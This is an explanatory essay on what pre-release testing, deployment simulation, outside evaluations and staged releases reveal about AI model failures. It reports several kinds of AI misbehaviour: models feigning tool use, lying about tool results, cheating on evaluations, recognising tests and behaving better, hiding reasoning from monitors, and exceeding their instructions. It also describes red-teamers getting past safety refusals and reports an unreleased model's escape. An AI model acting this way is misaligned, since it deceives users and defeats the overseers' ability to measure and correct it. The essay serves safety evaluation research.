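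The earlier failure may have helped OpenAI make the better decision. Until the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they didn't directly block launches. In its May 2025 review, the company promised to change that, and less than a year and a half later it held back a model partly for deception. If the two are connected, this is a good example of how iterative deployment is supposed to work, with a public failure leading to a stricter rule for later models. OpenAI hasn't said that they are, and by September 2026 it had other reasons to be careful, including the escape of an unreleased model that led it to pause training in August.

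Stopping the release still depended on OpenAI's willingness to do so. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for stopping it but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide. That argument seems right even for someone who trusts OpenAI's tests. In April 2025 the company had seen warning signs and launched anyway, and no outsider could have overruled it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception".

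### Which of these discoveries needed the general public?

Use tends to reveal more than testing for several different reasons, and only some of them require a general release.

Having many users matters most when a failure is rare or when a developer needs to know how common something is. OpenAI could estimate a figure like 0.07% only because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and a small trial would include hardly any of the users counted in that figure. Having many users mattered much less for exposing GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared throughout ordinary conversations, and hardly at all for exposing the voting errors.

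Vulnerable users are hard to replace in testing. Company staff and hired testers include few people in the middle of a crisis, and a tester pretending to be in one will probably write tidier messages than a frightened person would. Clinicians can help by drawing on cases they know from practice, but they are less able to predict what people will start using a chatbot for. OpenAI learned about one such use by watching deeply personal conversations become more common. But general release exposes people in crisis to an untested model without their consent or any supervision. A medical trial wouldn't be allowed to do that, and it's fair to ask why facts discovered this way should count in favour of early release.

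A developer can collect many long conversations without releasing a model to the public. Microsoft learned from its 2023 preview of the Bing chatbot that long chats could make a model's responses go wrong, but a few hundred volunteers could have produced such chats in an afternoon. A 30-day hold is too short, however, to reveal a user's attachment to a chatbot that grows over six months.

Developers prepare more thoroughly for hostile users than for any other group. Red-teamers can play the part before launch and report what they find, whereas real attackers keep their methods secret, so a developer learns from them only when its monitoring catches them. But the public includes more attackers than any company could hire, with more patience and stranger ideas, so some ways around a model's safeguards come to light only after release.

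Independent scrutiny requires access, and general release gives everyone access. The researchers who tested voting answers didn't need the companies' permission, and a company that picks its own testers could leave out those likely to cause it trouble. But outsiders can also do excellent work before release. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the public did. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its team switched off the separate filters that normally screen for dangerous biology and asked the model for help with evading biosecurity screening. An early version rarely refused, although earlier models had refused. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

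With the filters on, every version SecureBio tried refused throughout. Ordinary users would therefore have seen the model behave well, and even extensive public use was unlikely to reveal that one of its two layers of protection was missing.

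## What can be learned during a hold, before any customer has access?

During a hold, a developer can't see how the public would use its new model, but it has many conversations between the public and its older models. OpenAI has begun to replay such conversations with unreleased models to estimate how often the models will misbehave, a method it calls deployment simulation. A developer can also have its own staff use the new model in their work and give outside evaluators access to it.

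### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Testers usually write or pick prompts that they expect to cause trouble. This is a good way to find out how badly a model can behave, but a poor way to estimate how often it will do so in ordinary use, and it misses whatever nobody thought to try. Models also recognise many tests, and may behave better because of it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to avoid these problems by starting from real conversations. Their method, which OpenAI published in June 2026, has five steps:

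1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already on the market. In each, keep everything up to one of the user's messages, and delete the old model's reply and whatever followed.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a way of grading each kind of misbehaviour, old and new, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
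5. If the company releases the model, grade real conversations with it in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026, after removing identifying details. Another OpenAI model graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. The sample excluded anyone who had refused to let OpenAI use their data, business customers, outside developers' products, OpenAI's coding tool and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to consumers' ordinary chats.

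### How accurate were the forecasts?

A developer first wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. The researchers compared the simulation with a test that OpenAI already uses before launches, made up of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content over three launches. The real rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again.

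However, nobody knows which rates will move that much until after the release. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. For the 14 small changes, the difficult prompts were right in 9 and the simulation in 8.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical miss would be a forecast of 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse. This selection from the GPT-5.4 results includes some of the best and worst forecasts, all in cases per 100,000 replies:

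| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

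Lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result, more than tripled with the new model. The simulation forecast this increase almost exactly, and a developer with that forecast could have worked on the problem during a hold. The simulation was much less accurate on emotional reliance, forecasting a slight fall when the real rate more than doubled. OpenAI had already been slow to test for emotional reliance before launches.

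The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had run a search. This small deception first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues forecast that it would nearly vanish in GPT-5.4, but it occurred 21 times as often as they predicted. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using the same model, which should have reproduced the real rates. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live service. Without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed one of the main suspected causes, a mismatch in how the two systems generated replies.

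The simulation also failed to beat the simple guess that every rate would stay where it was with the previous model. It came closer than this guess for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. A method with no advantage would do at least this well about two times in three (p = 0.66). GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, which favours a guess of no change. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A guess of no change can never warn of a new problem, so this result counts against the simulation's precision more than against its use as a warning.

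The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence a little further. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the April forecasts, in which the simulation beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.047) after the team corrected an error it had found only after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts resemble a developer's position during a hold, and their advantage over the difficult prompts could more easily have been luck (p = 0.13). With only nine categories to compare, it would be hard to show a clear lead even for a good method.

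Finding a kind of misbehaviour that nobody expected is harder than tracking a known one. The researchers ran the automated search on replays with GPT-5.1 and found that the search would have exposed calculator hacking before that model's release. This was the only significant new misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT over the period. It was fairly common, so this one success is weak evidence of how well the search would find something rarer. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and it calls the method a complement to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

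### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every evaluation and misbehave after release. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". To measure it, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of ordinary tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones.

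The model recognized ordinary tests by their format, for example when a prompt read like an exam question. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments. Replays look real, which is unsurprising because everything in them except the last reply is real.

The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for remarks about being tested. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, but in 26.8% of the tests designed to catch a model scheming against its developers. A low rate of scheming in those tests is therefore hard to interpret, which is the strongest argument for replaying real conversations. The same difficulty supports early release equally well, because public use is the other way to observe how a model behaves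 when it doesn't identify the situation as a test.

### Replays depend on an earlier release

Deployment simulation replays recent conversations with a model that people already use, so it can replace part of what a developer would learn by releasing a new model only if the developer has released an earlier one. A company with no customers has no conversations to replay, and the same is true of one that publishes its models' weights and never sees how people use them.

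During a hold on a single model, the previous model stays on sale and people go on talking to it. Those conversations seem to be a good stand-in for conversations with the new model when it is only a little more capable. The researchers found that using GPT-5.2's conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour reduced accuracy less than the flaws in the replay system did. They warn against assuming the same for a model with new abilities. People mostly ask for things they think a model can do. If a new model were the first that could plan a house renovation and hire the builders, hardly any old conversations would contain such a request, and replaying them would show very little about how the model handled one.

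The method also stops after one reply. In early experiments OpenAI saw no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but its forecasts cover only what the model writes, not how it affects the reader. Replays would probably have revealed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, at least if the graders had been looking for it. They couldn't have shown whether the flattery made people act on impulse, or how an attachment to a chatbot grows over months.

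Rates of misbehaviour also change after a model is released. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more between weeks with one model than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI's changes to its standing instructions after launch may explain part of this. A forecast made during a hold therefore covers the first few weeks at best, and the developer has to keep measuring after release.

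### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can't see a company's private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether they could use public ones. The test used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to have their conversations published. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

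The forecasts were rough but informative. Average errors for the three newest models stayed below a factor of three, although some individual forecasts were out by a factor of ten. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in WildChat replays at close to its real rate, though no one had seen that behaviour in 2023.

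Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either, but Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar faults only from 3.6 to 4.0. Errors grew about threefold, however, for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact, presumably because the doubt appears only in the reasoning.

WildChat works much less well for agents. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task is complete, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Old chats like these can't show what a model does when someone leaves it to work on a company's files for a day, which is the kind of work frontier models increasingly do. Sheahan and Carroll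 want developers to help build public collections that include agents' tasks and to check them against private data.

Sheahan and Carroll also made a comparison that no company could make with private data. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. Everyday chats may reveal something about dangerous tendencies, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which is right. The judge may also have favoured its own company's models. A second judge produced nearly the same order, but it came from OpenAI too.

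An outside evaluator can use public conversations such as WildChat instead of the developer's data, but still needs access to the unreleased model. During a hold, the developer decides who gets that access unless the rule provides otherwise.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agent tasks are harder to replay because agents act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps, reading files, running programs and contacting other systems. If testers let an unreleased model repeat such a task on live systems, the test could cause the damage they want to predict.

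OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. The simulating model could consult the record of what originally happened, a copy of the code from that day, a store of past tool responses and a read-only connection to the network. Williams and colleagues then showed a judge model one real record and one simulated record and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulating model had none of these resources, the judge picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

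One check on the resulting forecasts is encouraging. OpenAI used replays to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June 2026, would more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The company's monitoring of staff use showed a rise of similar size. The check wasn't fully independent, since some of the replayed tasks came from staff use of a nearly finished version of the same model. OpenAI also admitted that it couldn't fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release, because it had changed the simulation too much between the two. The method's main attraction is that developers can check its forecasts, so they need to keep the simulation stable enough to do that.

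The results for the next model were better but harder to trust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for seriously objectionable behaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. The judge mistook the simulated record for the real one only 42.6% of the time, so the simulation had become somewhat easier to spot.

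OpenAI then looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated suspicion of a test therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although a model might suspect one without writing it down. The same system card reports that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what appears in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating details there. OpenAI reads the chain of thought both to count misbehaviour in replays and to look for signs of evaluation awareness. If this trend continues, both measurements will become less reliable, and a longer hold wouldn't fix that.

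### What staff use revealed

Replays cover tasks that people have already given to an earlier model, while staff can give an unreleased model new ones. The best-documented case is OpenAI's staff trial of a model for very long tasks, the same model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and then restored access. Its existing evaluations had missed the model's tendency to exceed its instructions, partly because OpenAI had designed them for models that work for shorter periods.

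While fixing the problem, OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and that training them to remember improved their behavior over long tasks. Its new monitor checks whole sequences of actions and can pause the work and alert the person in charge.

Before giving staff access to the model again, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test was imperfect because a model doesn't always behave the same way when a situation is replayed. In the several weeks after OpenAI restored limited access, it saw no serious evasion of the safeguards. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and the company has since been tuning it to interrupt people less often.

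A release hold allows staff to try a model, though this has its own dangers when the model is prone to exceed its instructions. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and restricted their use at first. The company then based its monitoring system for customers on the one it had built for staff.

### How much can outside evaluators do?

Outside evaluators are more independent than a company's staff, but they usually have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

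Other cases look similar. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have made public. The blogger compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. For recent models, the shortest period listed is the three working days that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to test Claude Opus 4.6. The longest is for GPT-5, which the evaluation organisation METR received four weeks before release and worked on for three weeks.

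According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems. They seldom have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that went wrong. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. The model misbehaved very little, falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, but it expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Given how often this happened and how little time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

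Longer testing requires the developer to assign staff to supervise it and may delay the launch, and the model may change so much that the evaluators end up having tested something else. Short tests can also miss the final version if they come too early. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that in April 2026 AISI's experts needed six hours to find a general technique for getting past GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI couldn't verify the final version before its public release. A hold that began once the safeguards were final would have left time for that check. A 30-day hold contains about 21 business days, so it would give evaluators roughly the time the European code asks for if they got the finished system on the first day.

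What evaluators can learn during a hold depends on their access to the model as well as the time they have. Often they can only send it questions and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access and consider it unreliable for finding hidden behaviour that only an unusual input would trigger. Evaluators who can retrain the model on their own data, or inspect its internal calculations, can find abilities that questioning misses. Companies worry that deeper access could leak their trade secrets or the model itself. The researchers think companies can mostly manage this risk, for example by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. They also doubt that deeper access can make up for less time, since evaluators generally need more time to use it.

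METR (2026) couldn't properly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, even with unusually good access that included its chain of thought and a version without the usual safeguards. METR measures the length of a software task by the hours it would take a skilled human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

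METR treated none of these as a sound measurement. It still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

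METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse things too. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR argues that evaluators can't tell whether this has happened from the usual pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Public release wouldn't answer the question either, since customers see even less of those systems than METR does.

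## How many users does it take to reveal a rare failure?

Staff use, replays and outside tests involve far fewer uses than a public service does, so they can miss rare failures. How much evidence a developer loses because of a hold depends partly on how rare the failure is and how many uses the developer can collect without a general release.

### The chance of seeing a failure once

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and each use is independent of the others. A single use goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* uses all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

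1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure happens on average once in 100,000 uses, 100,000 uses give only a 63% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, the developer needs about 300,000. In general, if a failure has a small probability *p* per use, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3/*p* uses, because the chance of not seeing it in *n* uses is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3.

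By the same rule, a developer who sees no failures in *n* uses can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Medical researchers use this to interpret trials in which nobody had a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long, before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

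This problem is especially severe for carmakers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars' safety before release, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to cover such distances. AI developers can accumulate uses of a model much faster than carmakers can accumulate test miles.

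### A small release compared with a public service

For illustration, assume that a limited release includes 20 organisations, each making 1,000 requests a day, and that a public service handles a billion requests a day. The table shows how long each would have to run for a 95% chance of a failure occurring at least once.

| Failure rate | Uses needed | Limited release (20,000 a day) | Public service (1 billion a day) |
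|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.6 hours | Under a second |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 days | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1,500 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 410 years | 3 days |

A 30-day hold with this limited release would produce 600,000 uses, enough to find failures as rare as 1 in 200,000. Finding a 1-in-10-million failure in the same 30 days would take a million requests a day, for example from 1,000 organisations, which is still only a thousandth of the public traffic.

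The public service finds the failure sooner than the limited release, but not after fewer occurrences. In both, the failure happens three times on average in 3/*p* uses, which take 43 minutes in the public service and four years in the limited release. After that, at a billion requests a day, a 1-in-10-million failure keeps happening about 100 times a day until the developer fixes it, compared with about once every 500 days in the limited release. The faster warning is well worth having if the failure is a silly answer, but if it is working instructions for a weapon, the three cases that produce the warning may already be too many.

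### Failures that nobody reports

The formula assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a fraction *d* of them, the developer needs 3/(*dp*) uses. If they notice half, the number doubles, so the limited release needs 30 days instead of 15 to find a 1-in-100,000 failure, which is all of a 30-day hold. On average, 3/*d* failures, rather than 3, occur before the developer has a 95% chance of hearing about one. If voters noticed only one wrong deadline in 100, about 300 of them would have received a wrong date by then.

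This gives a small trial an advantage that the table doesn't show. If trial users report 90% of failures and the public reports 1%, the trial produces failure reports as fast as a public service with 90 times its traffic.

A developer may also need more than one report to recognise a new kind of failure. When Williams and colleagues planned their search for new misbehaviour in ChatGPT, they assumed that it would reliably find only kinds that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 samples, the search could therefore rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. The simple 3/*p* rule would have given 1 in 233,000.

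### Measuring how often a failure happens

Seeing a failure once is enough for a developer to know that it exists, but developers often also need to know how common it is or whether an update has made it worse. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a 1-in-100,000 failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million answers. That is more than 30 times as many as it takes to see the failure once.

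Comparing two models is also expensive. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the true rates are the same, the test will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true rates differ by the stated amount, the test will detect the difference 80% of the time.

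OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new model doubled this rate to 0.14%, detecting the change would take roughly 34,000 users in each group, or 67,000 in all. Seeing a single affected user would take only about 4,300. Hickey and colleagues note that halving the difference generally quadruples the sample needed. A rise from 0.07% to 0.105% would take about 112,000 users per group, a little over three times as many, because the variance is also smaller at the lower rate.

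The calculation needs two comparable groups, so these large numbers don't necessarily favour general release. Once everyone has the new model, the developer has no comparison group, and a rise in distress might come from the season or the news. A trial that randomly assigns the new model to some users and leaves the rest with the old one keeps the comparison. OpenAI could run such a trial with 67,000 of its 800 million weekly users, fewer than one in 10,000. A developer with 20 business customers would need about 3,400 participants from each, and people at work might rarely confide in a chatbot.

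### Which failures more users won't reveal

A limited release can't reveal a failure that none of its users would trigger, however long it lasts. Kim and colleagues found an unusually clear example in school maths problems. They wrote templates in which the names and numbers could vary, and gave small models about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one OpenAI model's errors came when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. A tester who left out that fraction would have concluded that the model was several times more reliable than it was, no matter how many questions they asked with other fractions.

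A failure can be rare overall but much more common in certain conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a model gives dangerous encouragement in 1 of every 1,000 replies to those messages. The overall rate is then 1 in 10 million, and a random sample would need 30 million messages to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A tester who could collect only messages showing those signs would need 3,000. Public use is therefore a very inefficient way to study a failure when the developer knows who is at risk, but it is much harder to replace when the developer doesn't.

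Medical trials have a similar problem with volunteers, who may be unusually careful about their health or unusually ill (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). Assigning treatments at random makes the groups within the trial comparable, but it doesn't make the volunteers resemble everyone else. Organisations that sign up for an early AI model probably have more technical skill than most, and may catch mistakes that would mislead other people.

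Some failures have no fixed rate per use because they depend on how many other people are using the model. If one job applicant uses a chatbot to write a cover letter, the employer gets a better letter, but if every applicant does, employers can no longer learn anything from the letters. A limited release would show only the first effect, and even a million users might be too few to show the second if they were spread across the world. A trial covering nearly everyone in one town or profession would probably reveal more.

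Adding users also doesn't help reveal harms that take months to appear. A 30-day trial with 34,000 users adds up to about a million user-days, but nobody in it has used the model for six months.

Attackers break the formula in a different way, because they can repeat a request until the model gives a harmful answer instead of waiting for a failure to happen by chance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on a single attempt. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. An AI judge graded the answers, and wrongly flagging one safe answer in 10,000 would be enough to produce a false alarm for 63% of the requests. The judge's error rate was evidently lower than that on Olmo-3-7B,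 where it flagged at least one answer for only 18% of requests.

Rewording a request can help an attacker even more. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase requests, without trying to trick the target, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. One request had about 5 chances in a trillion of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, and a paraphrase of it had about 1.5 in 1,000. Random users sending the original request would hardly ever get a harmful answer, but an attacker could get one in an afternoon by trying a few dozen wordings.

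A few experts may be better at revealing this kind of failure than millions of ordinary users. British experts got past GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. But attacks and other tests that use prompts chosen to cause trouble don't show how often a failure occurs in ordinary use. A developer can use an attack to find out whether a model can leak a weapon recipe, but needs to know how often failures occur to decide how many support staff to hire for complaints.

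### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. If a developer sends 900 requests and sees no failure, the 3/*n* rule says only that the rate is probably below 1 in 300. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each request by measuring how close the model came to failing. Their method has four steps:

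1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 requests of the kind users will send.
2. For each request, estimate the probability that the model's reply shows the bad behaviour. This may mean asking the same thing many times, or calculating the probability of a particular bad answer directly from the model.
3. Convert each probability *q* into a score, −log(−log *q*), and take the ten highest scores. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should then fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises.
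4. Extend the line to the share 1/*n* to forecast the riskiest request among *n*.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this kind of forecasting on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, so the researchers could check forecasts from small samples against the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

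An estimate that is off by a factor of ten is too rough for predicting how many people a failure will affect, but it could be enough for a developer to conclude that a failure absent from testing will probably appear after release. A limited release could supply the requests needed for such estimates, so developers might be able to use its 600,000 uses to predict failures much rarer than those that occurred in them.

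The method makes several assumptions, most of which Jones and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that the test requests resemble the ones users will send and that attackers won't change their approach in response to the model. The forecast rests on only ten requests, so an unlucky sample can distort it. The researchers tested the method on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the sample. They expect it to work for billions of requests too, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion means extending the line twice as far on a logarithmic scale as in their tests, and nobody has checked the method in that range.

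Most of their tests also used the probability of one particular bad answer, because asking thousands of times is expensive. Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers of any kind with fewer samples. They alter a copy of the model's internal calculations so that it misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and count each harmful answer as its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Averaging over all the samples corrects for the alteration. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a 1-in-10,000 risk. Ordinary sampling would need 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure even once. The method requires the model's weights, so most outside evaluators couldn't use it, and the researchers tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Liu, Didier and colleagues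 (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered copy by spending more of the sampling on half-finished answers that seem to be heading toward a failure, but they also need access to the model's internals.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model produces rare behaviour, using only its answers. The method generates random prompts, keeps the ones with the worst results, creates variations on those, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach events with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers that waste computing power. But the prompts come from a mathematical procedure,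 not from real people, and the researchers warn that the results don't estimate how common the behaviour would be in use. The results are better suited to comparing models.

All of these methods need someone to define the bad behaviour beforehand so that a program can score it. They could have estimated how often GPT-4o would encourage a dangerous impulse if someone at OpenAI had thought to test for it.

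## What did staged releases reveal, and what did they miss?

Developers have released models in stages since 2019. The useful facts about each case are who had access, how long each stage lasted, what the developer found and what it changed before widening access. The 2026 releases matter most here because those models could do serious damage and because the US government interrupted one release and delayed another.

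### From GPT-2 to a browser agent

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion, and shared larger versions early with a few research partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes OpenAI's aim of giving "people time to assess the properties of these models". Researchers at Cornell asked readers to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The second-largest version scored 6.72 and the largest 6.91, so releasing the largest seemed to add little danger, and OpenAI released it.

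That is an example of one stage informing the next, but OpenAI's other finding was weaker. It reported no strong evidence of misuse, yet it had published the weights and couldn't see what most people did with them. Two Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model that August, which gave OpenAI less reason to wait.

OpenAI hosted the image generator DALL-E 2 itself, so it could monitor how people used it. It opened a preview to invited users in April 2022. They flagged biased and sensitive images, and in July OpenAI changed the system so that a request for a picture of a chief executive, for example, returned a wider range of people. OpenAI's own risk report had already described this bias when the preview opened, so users contributed examples of a known problem and perhaps some pressure to fix it.

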